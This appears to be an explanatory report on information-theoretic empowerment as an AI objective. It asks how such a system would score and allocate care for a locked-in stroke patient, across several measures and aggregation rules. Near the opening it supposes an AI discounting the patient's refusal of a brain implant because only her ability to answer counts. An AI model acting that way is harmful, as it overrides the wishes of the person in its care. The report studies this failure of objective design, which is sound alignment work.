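# How an empowerment-maximizing AI would value and treat severely disabled people

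## What empowerment measures and what locked-in syndrome is

In AI research, empowerment measures how much a person, an animal or a machine can change what happens next by acting. Several researchers have proposed it as a goal for AI systems. An AI with this goal would try to expand what people can do, rather than guess what they want and try to provide it. The consequences are much less clear for people who can act very little than for most users, for whom the goal sounds harmless, even generous.

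Suppose a stroke has left a woman with locked-in syndrome. She is fully conscious but can move only her eyes, and she looks up for yes and down for no. An AI system schedules her nurses and orders her equipment, and its designers have told it to maximize human empowerment. It might do a great deal for her, since a device that let her type would multiply what she can bring about, or very little, if the same money would buy more options for somebody else. If a surgeon offered her a brain implant that would let her write and she looked down, the system would follow its instructions by giving weight to her ability to answer but none to her refusal.

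### How the measure works

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, introduced the measure with animals and robots in mind, and wanted it to fit any creature. More sugar is good for a bacterium, higher rank for a chimpanzee and more money for a person, and they argued that all three bring more options. They measured options with information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication channels, because counting the available actions would not account for cases where two actions have the same result or one action has a different result every time.

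The trick is to treat a person's action as a message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. Imagine an observer who sees only the outcome and tries to work out which action produced it. *Mutual information* is how much the outcome tells that observer, on average. Its unit is the *bit*: one bit is a reliable choice between two outcomes, two bits a choice among four, and each further bit doubles the number. Mutual information depends on habits, though. Someone who always presses the same button conveys nothing, however many buttons work. *Channel capacity* takes habits out of it: it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Empowerment is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world:

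$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is the action or sequence of actions, and $S$ is the state that follows. $p(a)$ is the probability that the person chooses action $a$, and empowerment is the largest value that can be reached by varying these probabilities. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once it is known.

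Suppose a panel has four buttons, and each always takes a person to a different room. If the person presses them equally often, $H(S)$ is 2 bits, and knowing which button was pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons lead to the same room, the outcome is certain and empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also 0 if every button sends the person to one of the four rooms at random, because the outcome is uncertain but doesn't depend on which button the person presses.

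Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, show that when every action has one certain result, empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The agent in their maze example can stay put or step in one of four directions. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but on open floor they end on only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits. From the dead end of a corridor one square wide, the same sequences end on only six squares, which gives 2.6 bits.

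Calculating empowerment requires choosing a time horizon, the number of steps ahead to consider, and deciding where to measure the effects of the agent's actions. Klyubin and colleagues counted only effects that reach the agent's own senses. If someone can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, that ability adds nothing to their empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) instead measures effects on the state of the world. If the woman can switch off a lamp in a room she cannot see or hear, that ability adds to her empowerment only under the later definition.

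The formula has no term for pain, pleasure, wishes or consciousness. Salge and colleagues write that losing all empowerment is, from this perspective, "equivalent to the agent's death". They saw this as a merit, because an agent that maximizes its empowerment will avoid dying without a separate instruction. But it also means that a conscious person with no way to act gets the same score as a dead person.

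### Why give this aim to an AI

Many methods for building helpful machines begin by inferring a person's goal, and the machine gives the wrong help when it infers the wrong goal. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot guesses B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C without guessing, because each leads somewhere new. It leaves A shut because the person could not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

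They also imagine someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through or move the objects, and their method favours moving the objects so that the person can still act for themselves. Clearing the hallway gives no new options to someone who cannot walk unless she has a wheelchair she can steer. The same aim that spares most users unwanted help would, in her case, favour changing her equipment or her body.

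Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed empowerment as an alternative to the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them and must preserve itself. They argue that nobody can define "harm" exactly enough for a machine, since even lawyers still argue over the word. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which can be defined mathematically without relying on such words. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam with its body. The robot has a reason to do this only when the person is near enough to the beam to get past. Otherwise, it has a reason to keep its distance, because a robot standing too close gets in the person's way.

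Salge and Polani said that this was not a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They also said that it depends on the robot's model of what the person can do and perceive, and on the time horizon. A system that didn't register eye movements as actions would put the woman's empowerment at zero. With a short time horizon, a robot would stop a bullet but would assign no value to anything that is unpleasant now and helps later, which includes much of medicine.

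The boldest version of the proposal is Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Knowledge, wealth and health are useful for whatever people ultimately want, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI that increases people's power therefore serves nearly any aim they have now or might adopt later, and Cannell concluded that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values. One reader, building on a comment by Charlie Steiner, objected that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving, and suggested using learned human values for short-term wants and empowerment for the long term. This is a large concession for a patient, because comfort, company and a good night's sleep are mostly short-term goods, and an AI with empowerment as its sole objective would provide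 them only as far as they kept her able to act.

Researchers have since extended the idea from simulated robots to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make, without giving it any information about the programmers' goals. Their target was *effective empowerment*, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the future, given how that person actually behaves. This is easier to estimate than the maximum over all possible behaviour.

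Some researchers working on AI that empowers people now doubt that channel capacity is the right quantity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that it leaves out goals, ignores the limits of human reasoning and gives no rule for combining the empowerment of several people. They propose another measure, called goal-attainment power in this report, which is also in bits and reflects how many possible goals a person can reach and how reliably. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can pick an interface that gives a person wide influence over things that matter to no goal, instead of one that lets her attain every goal she might have.

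The woman's case shows how easily that could happen. A device that let her use ten yes-or-no signals to choose any of 1,024 abstract patterns on a screen would give her 10 bits. A device that used the same ten signals to make sure it called a nurse whenever she wanted one, and never otherwise, would give her 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own.

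### Locked-in syndrome

The woman has locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but almost totally paralysed, and can usually still blink and move her eyes up and down. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) lists the diagnostic criteria that the American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine recommends. The person keeps her eyes open, has her basic mental abilities, has little or no voice, is paralysed or very weak in all four limbs, and communicates mainly by moving her eyes or blinking.

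Plum and Posner introduced the term "locked-in syndrome" in 1966. The 2022 case report *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome with A Custom-Made Switch-Operated Voice-Scanning Communicator* describes its forms, which clinicians distinguish by how much movement remains. In the classic form, a person can only blink and move their eyes up and down. In the incomplete form, some other movement survives, usually in the fingers or toes. In the completely locked-in state, which medical papers also call total or complete locked-in syndrome, a person has no voluntary movement, even of the eyes. Doctors then need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to establish that the person is conscious.

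The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the brainstem. A clot or a bleed damages the front of the pons, the part of the brainstem that carries commands from the brain to the muscles. The cerebrum, on which thought and awareness depend, is mostly unharmed. Head injuries and tumours can do the same damage. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, leads to the same condition more slowly. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* (2025) describes a course that begins with weakness and muscle wasting and ends in the loss of all voluntary movement. After a stroke, a person may keep the same few movements for years or regain a little movement, whereas a person with ALS can expect to lose what remains.

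Locked-in syndrome is rare, but estimates of its prevalence differ by a factor of five. The 2025 EEG paper estimates that one person in 20,000 has it. Norwegian hospitals must refer every case to a single national unit, and according to the 2024 review *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*, its register held 51 people in 2021, or about one in 108,000 of the country's 5.5 million people. The Norwegian figure is more trustworthy because it counts actual patients, but doctors often miss the diagnosis, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

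People with locked-in syndrome are often young or middle-aged and can live for many years. Svernling and colleagues found ten people whom Swedish rehabilitation clinics had registered with the syndrome between 2007 and 2014. All ten had had strokes, at a median age of 49, and the youngest was 22. Earlier studies they cite report five-year survival as high as 81 to 86 per cent among patients who stabilise and survive the first year. Some patients live for decades, so an AI's decisions about their care could affect them for a long time.

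Four of the ten took part in the follow-up, and all four had someone to assist them around the clock. Two communicated mainly with an alphabet board and blinking. Typically a helper goes through the letters until the person signals at the right one, so every word takes the helper's time too. A third could speak and point at letters. The fourth blinked and used an eye tracker, a camera system that lets a person choose items on a screen by looking at them. The 2022 case report describes a device that reads the choices aloud for people who can work a switch but cannot use a screen.

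No treatment cures the established syndrome, according to *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* (2026). Rehabilitation produced no measurable gain in physical independence for the ten Swedes, who all still depended on others for daily care. Their communication did improve, so in the formula's terms they gained options even though their bodies changed little. Three of the four in the follow-up described their quality of life as good.

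No one has yet reported putting an empowerment-maximizing AI in charge of a severely disabled person, so the evidence on how it would value and treat that person is indirect. This evidence comes from derivations from the published formulas, experiments with assistants trained to empower their users, surveys and interviews with locked-in people, and medical records of refused treatment and rationed care.

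## How much a locked-in person scores

Empowerment measures what a person can do, and a locked-in woman's score depends heavily on which version of the measure is used. Some versions give her almost nothing, while others that are no harder to defend put her almost level with everybody else. Anyone can check these scores, because the formulas are public and her abilities are easy to put into numbers.

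If she can give one yes-or-no signal every five seconds, and a helper reads every signal correctly, her twelve signals a minute carry at most 12 bits, enough to pick out one of 4,096 messages. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) begins its survey of human information rates with the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one thing from about a million. She answers yes-or-no questions whenever she talks to anyone, and 20 of them take her 100 seconds.

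Her rate is 0.2 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a somewhat higher rate, 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, for pointing with one brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands. Her total also depends on what the system counts as an answer. If it counted keeping her eyes still as a third answer, besides up and down, each signal could carry 1.58 bits and she would have 19 bits a minute, with no change in her body.

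Zheng and Meister estimate that ordinary human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, or 600 a minute. The locked-in person's 12 bits a minute is 2 per cent of that. It gives her 4,096 options each minute, while other people have 2^600, a number with 181 digits.

### Where the ordinary figure comes from

The main example in Zheng and Meister is a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The estimate leaves out how hard the typist strikes the keys, and any yawns and blinks, because none of these changes the text. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, that one way to think of the rate is as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. The woman's signals are also binary decisions, so the two rates at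 least measure the same kind of thing.

The ordinary rate varies with the task. Zheng and Meister's survey gives about 5 bits a second for people in simple choice experiments, 10 for an expert player of the video game StarCraft, and 39 for speech across 17 languages. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated the mental capacity to select and prioritize information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, doubt that there is a fixed rate, since the rate they measured rose with the difficulty of the task. The woman's share in bits would be nearly 7 per cent if the ordinary figure were 3 bits a second and about half of 1 per cent if it were 39, so it is small across the whole range.

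A bigger problem is that 10 bits a second is the rate people achieve when a task fixes which differences matter. Empowerment counts every difference that someone can make to the outcomes on the system's list. If that list included the position of every finger, an ordinary person would have far more than 600 bits a minute. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The comparison therefore sets the woman's theoretical maximum against a low figure for everyone else, so 2 per cent probably overstates her relative score.

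There is still a good reason to keep the low figure, since it counts a person's decisions and leaves out the muscle control needed to carry them out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a skilled Rubik's cube solver, who makes only a few real decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also takes grip, finger placement and constant correction by touch, but these add nothing to the choice. An AI that counted every tremor of a person's hands would be measuring muscle activity, which few people would call power.

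### Misread signals and missing ones

So far the helper has read every signal correctly. When a reader gets a yes-or-no signal right with probability $p$, and the sender uses both answers equally often, the information it carries is

$$I = p\log_2(2p) + (1-p)\log_2\left[2(1-p)\right]$$

*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies this formula to the pixels of a picture. A perfect reader gets 1 bit, one that is 90 per cent accurate gets 0.53, and one that is 70 per cent accurate gets 0.12, which leaves the woman with 1.4 bits a minute instead of 12. The figure at 70 per cent is so low because a coin toss would be right half the time.

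Repeating a question makes the answer more reliable but takes longer. If the helper asks the same question nine times and goes with the majority, a signal with 70 per cent accuracy gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, but each yes or no then takes 45 seconds.

The score of 0 for a person in the completely locked-in state depends on what the system counts as an action. Zheng and Meister report that contestants who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in about 65 bits during 5.5 seconds of inspection, or close to 12 bits a second, before they start solving it. They argue that the muscles are not what limits people to about 10 bits a second. If so, someone who cannot move at all may still be choosing what to think about at roughly the usual speed. A system that had good enough brain recordings and counted brain states as outcomes might give her a score of hundreds of bits a minute.

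Jiang gives a reason for caution about this repair. A word can be active in the brain's language system as one of several candidates, and a person can prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang therefore counts a decoded brain state as something the person has expressed only when she selects and confirms it. A system that skipped that step could raise her score with messages she never meant to send, including a "yes" she was about to withhold.

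### Bits or options

The gap between 2 per cent and next to nothing comes entirely from the logarithm. Counting options without a logarithm has respectable precedent in economics. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) proposes three mild-looking conditions for ranking menus of options by the freedom they offer. Any two menus with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. Adding the same new option to two menus must not change which ranks higher.

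Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only consistent ranking that meets all of these conditions ranks menus by their number of options. Under the conditions, all single-option menus tie, and adding the same option to tied menus keeps them tied. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two menus of the same size also tie, so a larger menu always ranks above a smaller one.

For one person, in a world where the result of every action is certain, option counting and empowerment rank situations in the same order, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. But they give different sizes to the same gain. Under empowerment, one more yes-or-no signal a minute adds 1 bit to the woman's score and 1 bit to anyone else's. Under option counting, it adds 4,096 to her score and 2^600 to the other person's. This matters a great deal when a system adds up the scores of several people.

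The two measures also give different results when the outcome is uncertain. If an operation had an even chance of doubling her signals to 24 a minute or ending them, the average of 24 bits and 0 bits would be 12, the same as she has now, so a system that maximizes expected bits would be indifferent. Twenty-four signals can pick out 16.8 million messages, so the expected number of options would be about 8.4 million, compared with 4,096 now. A system that maximizes the expected number of options would therefore strongly favour the operation.

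Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objected in the early 1990s that counting options leaves out what they are worth. On his view, three options a person regards as bad, awful and gruesome do not give her as much freedom as three she regards as good, terrific and wonderful. The problem is clearest in the condition on single-option menus, under which the woman has as much freedom if she can only lie in pain as if she can only lie in comfort.

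Taking the logarithm doesn't answer this objection, because it changes the size of the number but not the list of options. Nobody will ever want to send most of the 2^600 messages that a typist could produce in a minute, and 4,096 well-chosen messages might cover nearly everything a person wants to say in that time. But the objection can also count against her, because some of the options she has lost, such as picking up her child, may be worth more to her than any number of messages.

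### The time allowed and the outcomes on the list

If every distinct message counts, her share in bits hardly changes with the time horizon. Over an hour she has 720 bits and an ordinary person has 36,000, so her share is still 2 per cent. But if the horizon is shorter than five seconds, she scores 0 because she has no time to signal. A robot that plans only a few seconds ahead, as one might to catch a falling cup, would treat her as if she had no power.

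The woman can score as high as an ordinary person when the list of outcomes is short and she has enough time to choose among them. Suppose the system counts only the state of her room, which has ten things that can be on or off, such as a lamp, a radio and a fan. The room has 1,024 possible states, so the maximum score is 10 bits, however fast a person is. The woman needs 50 seconds to send the ten signals that choose a state. An ordinary person needs about one second, assuming that equipment carries out the choice for both of them.

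| Time allowed | Every message counts: the woman | Every message counts: an ordinary person | Only 1,024 room states count: the woman | Only 1,024 room states count: an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 300 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 600 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 36,000 | 10 | 10 |

A locked-in person scores as high as anyone if she has a minute to act and the measure covers only the room she is in. This equal score is meaningful because much of what people want requires little precision or speed. A person who wants the window open is not much worse off for waiting 50 seconds.

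But the short list also leaves out abilities she has lost. Somebody who can set the same ten switches and then walk out of the room gets the same 10 bits, because the list does not include where a person is. A system that scored them as equal would have no reason to find her a faster device. The long list rates her as nearly powerless, which gives the system a strong reason to change that. The formula does not specify which list to use, so the designers have to choose.

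### What a helper adds

To switch on a lamp with her eye movements, she needs a person or a camera to detect them and a nurse or a machine to act on them. If the system measures effects on the world beyond her own body, her 12 bits drop to 0 whenever no person or machine is there to respond. Her score therefore depends on her helpers as well as on her. At 12 bits a minute, she could send 17,280 bits in a day if someone attended to her signals the whole time, but only 720 if someone did so for an hour.

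But no helper can raise her score above 12 bits a minute, because a result that depends on her only through her signals cannot contain more information about her choice than the signals do. One "yes" might lead a helper to blink a lamp, or to sell her house and move her across the country to live with her sister. Both count as 1 bit because each is a choice between two outcomes.

Predictive spelling software could let the woman write five times as much without raising her empowerment. If a helper finds each letter by repeatedly halving the alphabet, asking first whether the letter is in the first half, each letter takes five signals, and her 12 signals a minute produce 2.4 letters. If a program predicts English as well as it can be predicted, at about 1 bit per character, the same 12 signals produce about 12 characters. Both methods let her choose among 4,096 strings, so her empowerment is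 the same. Prediction only changes which strings those are, from mostly nonsense to things a person might write.

Jiang's account of ordinary action suggests that the locked-in woman is less unusual in this than she seems. A short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the speaker only has to supply a small update. Similarly, a typist decides on a word and leaves the finger movements to trained habit. Everyone acts by sending a few bits to something that can carry them out. The typist relies mostly on a spinal cord and practised hands, while the woman relies on a nurse, who has to be paid and isn't always available.

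A helper can do even more by making commitments in advance. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot that labels its buttons, which commits it to a complicated behaviour whenever the person presses one. In a later paper, they sketch a way to choose what the buttons should do. The robot starts with a few random possible goals and works out the best plan for each. It then groups the other possible goals by which plan serves them best, improves the plans, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

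With 12 signals the woman could choose among 4,096 such plans, and choosing "wash me, dress me and ring my sister" would take no more signals than choosing a pattern of lights. The labels add nothing to her channel capacity, since 4,096 unlabelled buttons would give the same 12 bits. They matter only under a measure that includes whether she can get what she wants.

### What she could do and what she does

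All these figures count everything she could signal, whether or not she ever does. Effective empowerment, the version researchers use to train assistants, depends on how she actually behaves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines it using how much an observer who knows the present situation would learn from the person's current action about the state of the world at a random later moment, with nearer moments more likely. Effective empowerment is the sum of these amounts over time, with later ones counting for less.

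Measuring effective empowerment avoids the absurd result of raising the woman's score for a device that offers 1,024 abstract patterns she never uses. But it gives a low score to a contented person. Suppose the helper asks every five seconds whether she wants things left as they are, and she looks up 99 times out of 100. Even if every answer is read correctly, each carries at most 0.08 bits, so she has just under 1 bit a minute. She would score higher with a device that misread three signals in ten if she were restless enough to use both answers equally often.

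Steady habits have the same effect. If she always asks for water when she is thirsty, and the system already knows she is thirsty, it can predict her request, so the request adds nothing to her score. An assistant could raise the score by asking her only about matters on which she keeps changing her mind. Channel capacity does not penalize settled preferences in this way.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge a related danger. A couple who have a child give up many of their options for holidays, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Their reason for trusting the measure anyway is a theorem, which links effective empowerment to how well people do by their own lights:

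$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have. $\beta$ describes how strongly she favours better actions over worse ones, and $e$ is the constant equal to about 2.718. If the system looks far enough ahead, a high $\mathcal{E}$ guarantees a certain level of reward.

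The inequality only bounds reward from below. When $\mathcal{E}$ is close to 0, the bound is also about 0, which everyone knew already. A contented woman with a low score may be getting everything she wants, so the theorem gives no grounds for inferring from her score that her life is going badly.

The theorem also rests on two assumptions that do not fit her. One is that a person is equally likely to want any possible state of the world. Suppose a world has 1,024 states that are abstract patterns and one in which a nurse comes when she is choking. Under the assumption, the nurse is no more likely to matter to her than any single pattern. Real wishes are less evenly spread, and hers probably centre on breathing easily, being free of pain, having company and being understood. Myers and colleagues note that a different spread of goals would require a correction that favours the states people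 are more likely to want, but to make that correction a system would need to know what people want, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

The other assumption is that, with unlimited time, the person and the assistant can reach every state from where they start. If the damage to her brainstem is permanent, she will never reach a state in which she walks to the window. A person with ALS permanently loses access to more states every month. The proof needs this assumption because it relies on the starting point ceasing to matter in the long run, but where these patients start always limits which states they can reach.

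Death breaks the assumption for everyone, since nobody returns from it, though this may matter little for a healthy person over the next few years. The locked-in person already cannot reach some of the most desirable states. Designers could exclude those states, and the assumption might then hold for a while, but the guarantee would cover only the remaining goals.

### Counting the goals she can reach

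Goal-attainment power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose instead, starts from the things a person might want. A goal is a set of states of the world, and the person has attained it when the world is in one of them. For each goal $g$, the robot works out how likely she is to reach it if she wants it, and discounts for delay:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the present state } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

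Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what may happen, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the value with every step of waiting. If everything ends with the goal unmet, $C_g$ is 0. The robot raises each of these numbers to a power $\zeta$, adds them up over all possible goals, and takes the logarithm:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Suppose the goals are the 1,024 states of the room and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per second. The woman needs 50 seconds to bring about any state she likes, so $C$ is 0.99 to the 50th power, or 0.605. Heitzig and Potham recommend setting $\zeta$ to 2, and squaring $C$ gives 0.366. The sum over 1,024 goals is about 375, and its base-2 logarithm gives her a score of 8.55 bits. The same calculation gives 9.97 bits for an ordinary person who needs one second. Her slowness therefore lowers her score by about 1.4 bits, or by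 only 0.14 bits if the robot assumes she is more patient, with $\gamma$ at 0.999.

The locked-in person scores well here because the list of goals is short. If each of the 2^600 messages that a typist could produce in a minute counted as a goal, the typist would score about 598 bits and she would score about 10. Heitzig and Potham's formula reduces the original disproportion only if someone decides that most of those messages are not separate goals.

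The choice of measure affects her score when her actions have unreliable results. Suppose that looking up brings water or juice at random, and looking down brings the radio or the television at random. An observer who sees what arrives can always tell which way she looked, so her channel capacity is 1 bit. But her chance of getting any particular one of the four things is at most one half. The squares of those four chances add up to 1, which gives her a goal-attainment power of 0. If up always brought water and down always brought the radio, she would have 1 bit under either measure.

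Misreading also lowers her score more under this measure than under channel capacity. With one yes-or-no choice and a helper who is right 70 per cent of the time, each of two goals has a chance of 0.7. The squares add up to 0.98, and the score is just below 0, while channel capacity would still give her 0.12 bits. A robot with this measure would therefore give high value to reading her answers correctly, and would sometimes check before acting. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong signal one time in ten, with $\gamma$ at 0.99 per step, and find that the robot should ask for one confirmation. Asking raises the person's power from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. They model the errors as the person's own slips, but a misread eye movement has the same effect. They argue that a robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

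They make a similar point about menus. A robot that maximizes channel capacity offers as many options as it can, whereas theirs stops adding options when more would cause too many wrong choices. The best number depends on how accurately the person chooses, and is about 19 for one setting of their model. Limiting the options seems a better fit for someone who has to go through every menu five seconds at a time.

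The score of a person in the completely locked-in state depends on details that have little to do with her. If each possible day counts as one goal, she scores 0 when her day can go only one way. When chance decides among 1,024 possible days, each goal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being met, and she scores minus 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham accept in the 2025 paper that power may be negative where someone has very little control. One reason they give for setting $\zeta$ to 2 is that it puts a person whose outcomes are decided by chance exactly as far below 0 as a person with full control is above it.

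Their 2026 version adds the rule that every state of the world, including the present one, must belong to some possible goal. She then always has at least one goal that is already met, so her score cannot fall below 0. It can also rise without her doing anything. Suppose her day consists of 24 different scenes in a fixed order, such as a wash, some music and a visit from her son. If discounting is slight, all 24 count as goals that she will attain, and she gets 4.6 bits although she cannot change any of them. That is more than she gets under channel capacity, which gives her the same minimum score as the dead. But unless the designers exclude the dead from the list of people, the same formula would also give 4.6 bits to a patient who had died, as long as the scenes in the room continued.

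The score depends largely on who draws up the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham concede that the choice of goals can distort the scores, because some goals come in many more variations than others. A thousand patterns on a screen could count as a thousand goals, while having a nurse come promptly could count as one. They suggest avoiding the choice by making every possible state a goal, but that goes back to counting outcomes, which Sen's objection was aimed at. They also suggest weighting the sum towards the goals a person probably has. The nurse would then count for more than the patterns, but the robot would have to find out what the woman wants.

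## Who gets the resources

An AI that looks after several people has to combine their scores into one total before it can decide how to spend money on them. For a woman with locked-in syndrome, the rule it uses to combine them can matter more than her score. With the same score and the same prices, she is the last person the AI would spend money on under one rule and the first under another.

Suppose the AI has 10 units of money. It could spend them all on a device that raises the woman's score from 1 bit to 2, giving her four outcomes to choose from instead of two. Or it could give one unit to each of ten able-bodied people and raise each of their scores from 10 bits to 11, or from 1,024 outcomes to 2,048. Every choice in this example leads to its outcome with certainty, so empowerment and goal-attainment power are equal.

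If the AI counts options, the device adds 2 options and the alternative adds 10,240. If it adds up bits, the device adds 1 bit and the alternative adds 10. The AI chooses the alternative over the woman's device either way, though by a much smaller margin when it adds up bits.

Heitzig and Potham propose an inequality-averse rule, which gives more weight to gains by the people who have least. In its simplest form, the AI calculates 2 to the power of minus each person's bits and tries to minimize the sum. One more bit for the woman cuts her term from 1/2 to 1/4, which lowers the sum by 0.25. One more bit for each of the ten able-bodied people cuts each of their terms from 1/1,024 to 1/2,048, which lowers the sum by about 0.005 in total. The AI would therefore choose to help the woman, because doing so lowers the sum about fifty times as much.

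| Rule | Value of helping her | Value of helping the ten | Able-bodied people who must gain a bit each to match her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting options | 2 | 10,240 | Less than 1 |
| Adding up bits | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Inequality-averse rule | 0.25 | 0.005 | 512 |

All of these rules at least include her, whereas an assistant built to serve a single user gives no weight to anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that such assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of its simulated layouts, depending on the conditions.

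### Where the inequality-averse rule comes from

In full, the rule is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the goal-attainment power of person $h$, and $P$ is the total that the AI tries to raise. Because of the minus sign, $P$ is highest when the sum is smallest. The positive parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the rule favours people with little power. Heitzig and Potham set it to 1 in their 2025 paper, and the fifty-to-one result depends on that value.

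The formula follows from a list of axioms, most of which seem harmless. The total must depend only on people's scores, not on whose they are, and it must rise whenever anyone's score rises. A person whose score is the same in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. The ranking must also stay the same if everyone's chances of reaching their goals shrink by the same factor. Because scores are logarithms, this lowers everyone's score by the same number of bits.

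These conditions leave only three kinds of rule. The AI can add up numbers that grow exponentially with people's bits, as it does when it counts options. It can add up the bits themselves. Or it can add up numbers that shrink exponentially with people's bits and try to keep the sum small. The woman loses under the first two, which are also the alternatives that Heitzig and Potham had to exclude.

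Their proof excludes them with either of two further axioms. One is inequality aversion, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. The other says that some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. A third axiom, which the proof introduces for a different step, would also exclude them. It requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged. If the AI counted options or added up bits, one such person would make the total infinite, whatever happened to everybody else.

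So Heitzig and Potham built in the woman's advantage on purpose, because their main worry is that AI will disempower people. Someone who thinks a bit is worth the same whoever receives it has no reason to accept the Pigou–Dalton principle. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how much inequality aversion they require.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person's score can be read as a measure of how likely she is to achieve a goal picked at random. Suppose there are 2,048 possible goals and everyone wishes for one at random until a wish comes true. The woman can bring about two of the goals, so she would need 1,024 wishes on average. With the device she would need 512. The alternative would take each able-bodied person from two wishes to one. When $\xi$ is 1, the inequality-averse rule amounts to minimizing the total number of wishes, so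 it favors the device, which saves 512 wishes, over the alternative, which saves 10.

### How much priority she gets

When $\xi$ is 1, the weight of a one-bit gain doubles with each bit a person is behind. The woman is nine bits behind the able-bodied people, so a one-bit gain for her counts $2^9$, or 512, times as much as one for any of them. With a smaller $\xi$, the weight grows more slowly. Below about 0.37, the AI would give the 10 units to the ten able-bodied people, and as $\xi$ approaches 0, the rule approaches adding up everyone's bits. As $\xi$ grows very large, the AI gives nearly all the weight to the person with the lowest score.

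The size of the gap also depends on what the AI counts as an outcome. If it counts every message, she has 12 bits a minute and an ordinary person has about 600. A one-bit gain to her would then outweigh the same gain to every able-bodied person who has ever lived, since the number of people needed to match it has 178 digits. If the AI uses the list of 1,024 room states, she has 8.55 bits of goal-attainment power and an ordinary person has 9.97, so a small gain to her counts only about 2.7 times as much as the same gain to an ordinary person. Even a designer who had chosen $\xi$ carefully could therefore change her priority drastically by changing which outcomes are on the list.

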